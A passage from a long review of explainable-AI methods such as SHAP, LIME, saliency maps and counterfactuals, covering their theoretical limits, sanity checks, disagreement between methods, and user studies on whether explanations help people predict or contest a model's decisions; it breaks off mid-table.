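Anyone who can run the model has a better option, which is to test it directly by changing the input. Running it once with Ana's payment record changed would show which bank she is dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries also work for harder questions, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Under that limit, a model that responds to a change at all must respond over a range of values, so random tries will eventually find one of them. In their example, an engineer wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5 per cent can shift the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 queries would detect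 such a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. An engineer can often run enough queries, but a refused applicant usually has no access to the model.

### Rankings of features

The order of the bars on a chart, which is all that many readers look at, can depend on how the bank stores its data. Kumar and colleagues show that duplicating a feature changes the scores under the conditional approach, which fills in absent features from customers who match the applicant. Suppose half of the first bank's customers have a high income, half have a clean payment record, and the two are unrelated. Ana's scores are then 0.25 for income and 0.20 for her record. If the bank stores the payment record twice under different names, income rises to about 0.27 and each copy of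 the record gets about 0.09. Income now looks three times as important as either copy, although no customer's output has changed.

When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining a model may change which one it relies on more, even if its accuracy stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. For example, if a model relies more on monthly salary and its retrained version relies more on annual salary, a faithful ranking of the two has to change, which makes it unstable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked.

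A ranking can also put a feature that makes no difference above the one that settles the output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. At the first bank, Ben's poor payment record guarantees a refusal whatever his income, so for him the record is relevant and income is not. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two inputs, A and B, in which Shapley values get this backwards:

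| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is A = 1 and B = 1, with an output of 1. As long as A is 1, B makes no difference. If all four cases are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Adding A first raises the expected output by 0.25, but adding it after B lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so A's Shapley value is zero. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. A person who used these scores to get a different output would try changing B, which has no effect while A is 1, and would leave A unchanged.

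B's SHAP score is accurate in its own terms, because cases with B = 1 have a higher average output. But that doesn't justify a score of zero for the only feature that can change the result. A different baseline doesn't fix the ranking either. With A = 0 and B = 0 as the baseline, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.0.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows the same problem in models whose output changes only gradually. Neither result establishes how often trained models behave this way. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to averaging outputs, not to Shapley's rule. The proposed repair gives a set of features the value 1 if the set guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't, then applies Shapley's rule.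 In the example, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under SHAP and the corrected scores on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for some of the data. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, about 0.2 or less for several larger tables, and zero for the digits.

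### What the reader must know about the model

In Ana's two-feature case, the chart excluded some models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when explanations do this in general. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that give the observed output for this person. They then remove any model that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs than before this removal. This is a low bar, because excluding a single pattern is enough.

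SHAP fails the test if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. When the software fills in absent features with random customers' values, a person's scores depend only on the overall average and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite list of other applicants in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing her scores. More charts don't help, because the proof works for any finite number of them.

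Other methods fail for similar reasons. Gradients are uninformative if the slope can change arbitrarily fast. A rule from Anchors is informative if it has no exceptions, but one that holds 99 per cent of the time is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, because the exceptions could be anywhere. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different output, since every closer case must then have the same output as the person's own, but practical search software doesn't guarantee this.

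Feature scores can be more informative if the reader knows that the model is simple. SHAP is informative for trees with a known maximum depth, and gradients are informative when there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. If Ana knew that her bank's model had no joint bonus, she could subtract 0.30 from 0.9 and correctly predict that a poor record would give her a score of 0.6. Even that knowledge may not be enough with continuous features. The feature score for her income would show how far it lifts her above the average, but she still wouldn't know the effect of a slightly lower salary if the income curve can be arbitrarily jagged.

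Every real tree has a finite depth, which makes the theorem less relevant in practice, but only for readers who know the limit. An engineer is much more likely to know it than an applicant. A stronger reservation is that Günther and colleagues count only what a reader can rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable, and accept that explanations can be useful as rough guides in debugging and data exploration.

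### Knowing whether the output is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals can't establish whether the bank made a mistake in refusing Ben, even if his intuitions about lending are correct. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise his chances, which he rightly finds absurd. If LIME's surrogate fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for someone similar to Ben, but it may still be right for Ben. Similarly, a counterfactual might show that the bank would have approved an almost identical applicant who deserved the same decision as Ben. One of the two decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither finding obliges the bank to reverse its refusal.

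Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence. Ben could show that the bad payment record belongs to someone else with the same name, and a query with the correct record would then show whether the decision changes. He could also produce evidence the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating might show her teacher earlier drafts. The bank could also retrain its model many times, varying only choices such as the random starting point. If 60 per cent of these equally well-supported models refused Ben and 40 per cent approved him, a model picked from them at random would have at least a 40 per cent chance of having judged him wrongly. This holds only if the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

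A loan officer who wants to catch the model's errors faces the same difficulty. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of knowledge: what the model will output, what the right answer is, and when the model is wrong. They prove that an explanation can improve the first kind even for a reader with no understanding of the task, but can't improve the other two once that reader has seen the model's output. The software computes the explanation from the model and the input, so the explanation adds no independent evidence about the truth. The proof also assumes that the model already outputs its best answer.

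Chen and colleagues imagine an alien that knows no human language and is sorting articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with the sports category, but it can't tell whether the link makes sense, so it does best by copying the model. A developer who already knows the right topic can see when the model is wrong and use the highlighted words to look for the cause, which is why explanations can help with debugging.

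At the other extreme, a perfect reasoner also gains nothing from an explanation. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that someone who has the features and the model's output, and knows exactly how they relate to the truth, can make the best possible decision without one. Real readers don't use all the information in front of them, so an explanation can still help by drawing their attention to something they know how to judge but have overlooked.

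That judgement can itself be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as important. The word can be a real cue, because paid writers had invented the fake reviews, all of them about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who didn't know this might think the city's name seems unrelated to honesty and overrule the model when it was right.

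## Tests of brittleness, and what an inaccurate explanation does to its reader

The proofs about feature scores cover whole families of possible models, but researchers also test explanation methods on trained models by changing something and checking whether the explanation responds as it should. Explanations should change a lot when researchers destroy what a network has learned, and stay the same when they change something irrelevant, such as the random numbers that LIME draws. Some popular methods have done badly on one test or the other.

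### Scrambling the network

Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random numbers and then made a new heatmap for the same photograph. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until nothing the network had learned was left. If a heatmap explains the network, it should then look quite different from the original.

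Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, produces sharper and more attractive pictures by discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, and so did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by a Grad-CAM map. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

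Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores, so the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative soon bore no relation to the original. The shape survives because the method multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network's weights are. An engineer who looks only at which areas are bright could mistake a randomised network's map for a working one's.

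In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten 0, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same afterwards can't have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

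Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the problem may lie in the test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and two similar heatmaps may both be correct. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one task, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. The trained network's heatmap covered only the espresso, while an untrained network's covered both pictures. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

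So Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the network altogether. But for an ordinary photograph of a single object, the user may see the same heatmap whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it, but they argue that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from mediocre ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the user's task.

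Researchers still run these tests on newer networks, but the result can depend on how they measure the similarity of two heatmaps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. After randomisation, the model's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet the tenth of the patches it marked as most important overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, when chance alone would give about 0.10. Cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps of positive numbers because it tends to be high even when they differ. RISE, a post-hoc method that hides random parts of the image, had the same problem. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

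Researchers also differ over SSIM, a common measure of whether two pictures have the same structure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves it out, citing a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation. But in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SSIM was the only one of three measures to detect a change in one method's heatmaps after the researchers randomised an image network's last three layers. SSIM was about 0.5, while the other two stayed at 0.99 or above. A report that a method passed therefore means little unless it names the measure.

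Larger networks don't reliably produce better heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 image models with between 7 million and 303 million weights, including two vision transformers. It used five methods to make heatmaps and checked how well the heatmaps matched areas that people had outlined, such as an animal in a photograph or an infection on a chest X-ray. In most comparisons, the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Some models made accurate predictions even though their heatmaps almost entirely missed the outlined area.

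Either the heatmap or the model could be at fault in those cases. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube used to treat it, an accurate heatmap should highlight the tube, outside the outline. The outlines of collapsed lungs were also easy to miss because they covered on average only 1.4 per cent of the image.

### Repeated runs and small changes

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, a review by Galinkin (2022), reports that common methods often failed to provide them, and that methods that alter the input and record the output, such as LIME, did worse than gradient methods. People can also manipulate explanations, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed for heatmaps.

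A sudden change in the explanation between two similar cases counts against the explanation method only if the model behaves much the same in both. If a bank's model approves applicants who earn £30,000 and refuses those who earn £29,999, two nearly identical people should get different explanations, because the model treats them differently.

Running a method twice on exactly the same case avoids this difficulty. LIME and KernelSHAP both draw random samples, so their scores vary from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation with a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each explanation was repeated with different random numbers for 120 people. Between runs, LIME's score for age typically moved by 0.44 per cent of the combined size of all the scores. This was about five times as much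 as KernelSHAP's, but still small, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Patel gave LIME 5,000 altered copies of each person, and its scores would have varied more with fewer. An engineer can therefore reduce this kind of instability by using more samples, which takes more computing time.

Stable scores can still be inaccurate. An edge detector, for example, gives the same output every time it is run on an image, but it doesn't use the model at all. In a fifth of the LIME explanations, the surrogate accounted for less than half of the variation in the model's outputs on the altered copies. Running LIME again would not have revealed this, because the poor fit comes from the linear surrogate and not from chance.

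Patel then rounded people's ages before passing them to the model, as a bank might if it sorted customers into age bands. The coarsest rounding used three bands, and one version recorded everyone under about 41 as 29. The model remained nearly as accurate overall, and its predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. Across six ways of rounding, KernelSHAP's score for age always moved by more than it did between ordinary runs, and in one case by 59 times as much. That multiple is large because the scores varied so little between runs. The typical shift ranged from 0.3 to about 5 per cent of the combined size of the scores. LIME's age score moved by more than it did between ordinary runs in only two of the six cases. For both methods, the top three features typically stayed the same.

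Part of the shift was legitimate, because the model received a different age. But if a letter told Ben that his age accounted for 15 per cent of his refusal, that number would depend partly on how the bank stores ages. In this experiment, a short list of the main reasons would have been more reliable than their percentages.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the output, rather than about the raw numbers, which 24 of the 25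 thought weren't comparable between methods. One participant had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

This can happen without any error in the calculations. At the bank where Ana's clean payment record lowers her score from 1.0 to 0.9, the record has a Shapley value of +0.30, but the method that removes one feature at a time gives it −0.10. A reader who sees both values but doesn't know they measure different things will probably conclude that one is wrong.

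Krishna and colleagues also measured how much six methods disagreed. On data about criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders when explaining a neural network. Disagreement was stronger on loan data with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is a feature. For the articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

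For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the image pieces they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and ranked them similarly (correlation 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of a picture, scored individual pixels, and their rankings were unrelated (correlation 0.001).

Researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, to find out how they chose between them. In a third of cases, participants preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer. In another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In a further 23 per cent, their reason was that LIME or SHAP suits data in tables. Choosing by intuition is risky for an engineer looking for a spurious cue, because a faithful explanation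 of a faulty model should look strange. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) still finds disagreement between SHAP and LIME when they rank the features of a credit-risk model by overall importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP.

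Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions, and attributes the differences between their explanations to the type of model. If Ben's bank switched to another type of model that made all the same decisions, he could get different reasons for the same refusal. However, the credit-risk study reports high agreement between models and weaker agreement between SHAP and LIME.

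Galinkin concluded that using explanation methods may be worse than using none. Whether that is true depends on how the explanations affect the people who read them, which tests on machines can't measure.

### How accurate a heatmap has to be

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a single style of heatmap and varied only its accuracy, whereas most studies of accuracy and understanding have compared real explanation methods, which also differ in appearance and complexity. Participants saw a jagged line on a chart with a heatmap over it, and had to predict whether an AI would label the line Class A or Class B. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew what a correct explanation was. Each line had 200 points, 30 of which formed either a peak, which meant Class A, or a valley, which meant Class B. The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar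 amounts, so the peak or valley was hard to find by eye. A correct heatmap showed participants where it was, but they still had to work out that peaks and valleys determined the class.

The researchers made the heatmap less accurate by moving it sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the true region. The 70 per cent version was shifted by about nine points along the line. The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one accuracy level. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

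| Heatmap accuracy | Participants | Correct test predictions | Participants who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants with 70 or 55 per cent accurate heatmaps did clearly worse than those with fully correct ones. Scores fell by about 8 percentage points when accuracy dropped from 85 to 70 per cent, but by only about 2 more when it dropped to 55 per cent, and the data rule out a loss of 10 points or more at that second step. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, below which additional errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that scores at 70 per cent were already so close to chance that they had little room to fall.

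The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent accuracy was inconclusive. Participants with the slightly inaccurate heatmap scored about 7 points lower on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This comparison matters for research because two real explanation methods could plausibly differ in accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Developers often present such a difference as an improvement, but the experiment doesn't show whether readers would benefit.

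Of the 51 participants shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, a score that guessing would produce only about six times in a thousand. Most of the others scored much closer to chance. Nobody shown heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent accurate got more than 15 right. Inaccuracy therefore seems to have reduced the number of people who learned the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Baer and colleagues don't know why so many participants failed to learn from a correct explanation. Some may have misunderstood the format, since 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap, and not the line underneath, when asked what pattern the AI used.

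People who predicted well couldn't always say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put an abstract shape into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without working out how the AI decided.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Of those shown the least accurate heatmaps, 37 per cent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of those shown fully correct ones. People who rated their understanding higher tended to predict somewhat better when the heatmap was correct, but this relationship mostly disappeared with less accurate heatmaps. A questionnaire would therefore have been least informative for the groups with faulty explanations.

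Every participant had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether inaccurate heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help. The errors were all sideways shifts, while a real method might scatter its errors or make the same one every time. Nobody knows where LIME or SHAP would fall on this scale, because their accuracy depends on which measure a researcher uses. The participants also had only the line and the heatmap to judge by. A loan officer, by contrast, could use her knowledge of lending to recover from a faulty explanation, or to convince herself that it was right.

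### Right answers with wrong reasons

Readers usually see the AI's answer as well, and a wrong explanation can make correct advice less useful. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, either text or example pictures. Some of the explanations were incorrect, and these lowered participants' accuracy, particularly among those who knew little about birds. An expert can also judge the suggestion by knowing a species' habitat and how the male differs from the female.

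Cabitza and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with logic puzzles, where misleading explanations influenced participants even though the AI's advice was accurate.

Incorrect explanations can impair people's judgment even after they stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI and written explanations. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people did worse both while using the AI and when they later classified buildings on their own. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, in which people pick up flawed reasoning from the explanation. For example, someone might learn, correctly, that a church is Gothic, but read that its round arches prove it. They would then look for round arches when classifying the next church without the AI, and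 get the answer wrong.

Baer and colleagues point out that these three experiments used explanations that were either right or deliberately wrong, whereas the explanations real methods produce are often partly right. The experiments also measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the AI. A strange explanation might have made participants distrust good advice. That could account for the results with birds and logic puzzles, but it doesn't easily explain why people in the architecture study did worse afterwards, when they no longer had advice.

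### Who can check an explanation

An engineer can catch many of these problems. She can run LIME again with different random numbers, measure how well its surrogate fits the model, compare its results with SHAP's, or scramble the model's weights and see whether the heatmap changes. If a feature appears in one run and disappears in the next, she can avoid raising a false alarm that the model relies on a spurious cue. Agreement between methods isn't always independent confirmation, though. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each feature's value by its slope. Both multiply slopes by the input or its distance from a baseline, so they can easily make the same mistake.

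Many people who work with explanations don't make these checks. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only 38 per cent had relied on sanity checks, and 24 per cent had either assumed faithfulness or not tested it. Forty-four per cent said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. More had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented (53 per cent) than because rigorous research supported it (29 per cent). The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

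Ben can't make any of these checks. He receives one chart, which the bank produced with one method and perhaps a single run, and he has no access to the model. He couldn't tell a wrong reason that sounds sensible from a right one, and he could spend a year paying off a debt that had little to do with why the bank refused him. The bank could protect him to some extent by repeating the calculation and leaving out any reason that didn't appear every time. He would still have to trust that the bank had done this, and that the remaining reasons were accurate as well as stable.

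## Experiments on whether lay readers can predict the AI

Ben can't check his chart against the bank's model, but the chart might still help him predict what the model would do with another application. Simulation tests measure this by asking people to predict the AI's output on a new or altered case. Many participants in these tests were not strictly lay users. Researchers testing heatmaps, for example, have often recruited people with technical backgrounds, who ought to find the task easier than Ben would. Weak results from such participants are therefore discouraging for lay users too, but strong results might not carry over.

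### What a fair test needs

A badly designed test can make a worthless explanation look useful. For instance, LIME's output includes a predicted probability, so participants who see it for the case they are judging can read off the answer without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that three earlier studies tested participants on the same cases that had been explained to them.

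In the forward-simulation test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the first 16. They then studied the first 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the model's output and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original output.

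The first round of each test served as a baseline, which Hase and Bansal say no earlier simulation study had. It isn't a perfect control, because participants might have improved in the second round simply by seeing everything twice. But they barely improved with several of the explanation methods, so repetition alone can't have helped much.

Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each class in the forward test, so that participants could not score well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. One of the two models was right about 83 per cent of the time, so that strategy would normally have scored about 83 per cent instead of 50. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the model's output half the time. Participants also had to answer every question, because letting them skip the hard ones would favour rules that are precise but apply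 to few cases.

These precautions make the test harder than everyday use, where the model makes far fewer mistakes. A participant who scores 70 per cent on a balanced test would probably predict the same model more accurately in practice, if only because she could often guess the right answer to the task, which the model would usually give.

### Five methods compared

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

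- LIME, limited to five features
- Anchors, the method that gives a nearly sufficient rule
- a "decision boundary" explanation, which changes the input step by step until the output flips
- a prototype model, which classifies each case by its closest match among a few dozen learned examples and displays the match
- a combination of all four

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had explanations. It sorts the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

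| Method | Income records (baseline 70.7%) | Film reviews (baseline 62.7%) | Forward simulation (baseline 69.7%) | Counterfactual simulation (baseline 63.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Combination | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

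Only the two results in bold were statistically clear, and LIME on income records was the only clear success for a post-hoc method. The other bold result was for the prototype model, whose explanation is not post-hoc because the match it displays is the one it used to classify the case.

Even this result is shaky, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. The researchers aimed for at least three full tests of each method on each type of data, so LIME's 179 responses on income records came from only a handful of people. The table also has 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 would look statistically significant by chance even if no method worked. Given the same uncertainty, some other methods may help more than the table suggests. The combination, for example, might have added as much as 17 points in counterfactual simulation, or slightly lowered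 accuracy.

One of the film reviews shows that an explanation can be useless for predicting a new case. The sentence called a film bittersweet and "rich with human events", and the model judged it positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the model's output flipped to negative. Anchors had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, but that rule doesn't apply to a sentence without the word. LIME had given all three words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so readers had no reason to expect from its list that replacing them would change the output. After participants had read an explanation, only seven of their 13 predictions were right.

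The participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both types of data, although it raised prediction accuracy by only one percentage point on film reviews. The combination came second on both and had no clear effect on accuracy for either. In the counterfactual test, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points, so ratings and accuracy may be unrelated. A developer who asked users which method they preferred would have learned little about which one helped them predict the model.

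### Heatmaps

Heatmaps are harder to use than a list of five features, because the viewer has to work out what a bright patch represents before applying it to another picture. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples: six in which the network had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it and three in which it had detected one that wasn't there. Half of the participants saw heatmaps on the examples, but none saw a heatmap for the photograph they were judging. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers to give each pixel a score.

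Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Bar charts of the network's scores for different objects had no clear effect on accuracy, and neither heatmaps nor bar charts changed how confident people felt.

The network reported an animal in ten of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. The participants didn't know this proportion and had no reason to answer that way, but because such a score is possible without understanding the network, their scores are weak evidence that they understood it.

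Participants were especially poor at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted its answer for 79 per cent of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 47 per cent of its false alarms and 37 per cent of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be correct in 67 per cent of cases, but it was correct in 43 per cent. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks or include photographs in which the network correctly found no animal, so these breakdowns are only suggestive.

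The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed features that they thought the network responded to. Things a heatmap can point to, such as legs, ears or an outline, made up 84 per cent of the features listed by participants who saw heatmaps and 55 per cent of those listed by participants who didn't. Participants without heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often. A heatmap can't mark blur, poor contrast or bad lighting, because these affect the whole picture, and it may draw attention away from them. It also shows almost nothing when the network misses an animal, which is when a viewer most needs an explanation. Even a viewer who correctly learns that legs matter doesn't know how far the score would fall if a fence hid them.

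Later studies have found similarly uneven benefits. *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), a thesis that reports four user studies, concludes that saliency maps improve people's predictions only moderately. According to *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), Colin and colleagues tested Grad-CAM with three image classifiers in 2022 and found that it helped people predict one of them but not the other two.

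Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant used only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three photographs of the same kind of object with heatmaps, estimated how often the network classified that kind of object correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. The winner depended on the yardstick:

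| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction ratings | No clear difference between the methods |
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy | Grad-CAM 18 points, Guided Backpropagation 20, LIME 21 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | Grad-CAM 37%, Guided Backpropagation 39%, LIME 40% |
| Seven mathematical measures of heatmap quality | Guided Backpropagation best on four, Grad-CAM on two, LIME on one |

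Guided Backpropagation came first on most of the mathematical measures, although its heatmaps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Grad-CAM passed that test, and participants who saw its heatmaps made the best estimates in this experiment. But its advantage was small, and its lead over Guided Backpropagation in predictions about single photographs was not statistically significant. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods was better than no heatmap. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96 per cent of participants had agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps.

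Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates in rounds where the heatmaps had better mathematical scores. They found 12 clear relationships, but in seven of them better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people using Grad-CAM or LIME gave better estimates when the heatmaps were less stable under small changes to the image. The most promising measure was the share of the heatmap that fell inside a box drawn around the object. A higher share went with better estimates for two of the three methods. The analysis covered only 12 kinds of object, so individual relationships could easily be due to chance. But earlier work that Kares and colleagues cite found similar results. Colin and colleagues found that measures of faithfulness didn't track how much heatmaps helped people predict a network, and Nguyen and colleagues found that overlap with the object didn't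 indicate how well people could judge whether an output was correct.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how complicated things work until they have to explain them. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth after finding that laypeople rated their own knowledge lower once they had tried to explain a device or apply what they knew. The illusion arises partly because people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. A chart of feature scores may encourage this mistake, since it lists a score for each feature but leaves out how the features interact.

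In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among people reading SHAP scores. They tested 40 people recruited through a university, with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online participants with at least an undergraduate degree. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders on a website that showed an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. A table listed 16 loan requests, with seven facts about each that the AI had used. The table shaded facts red if they raised the estimated risk and blue if they lowered it, and the strength of the shade depended on the SHAP score. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the AI's prediction.

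Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of particular values and how features interacted.

| Point at which participants rated their understanding | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
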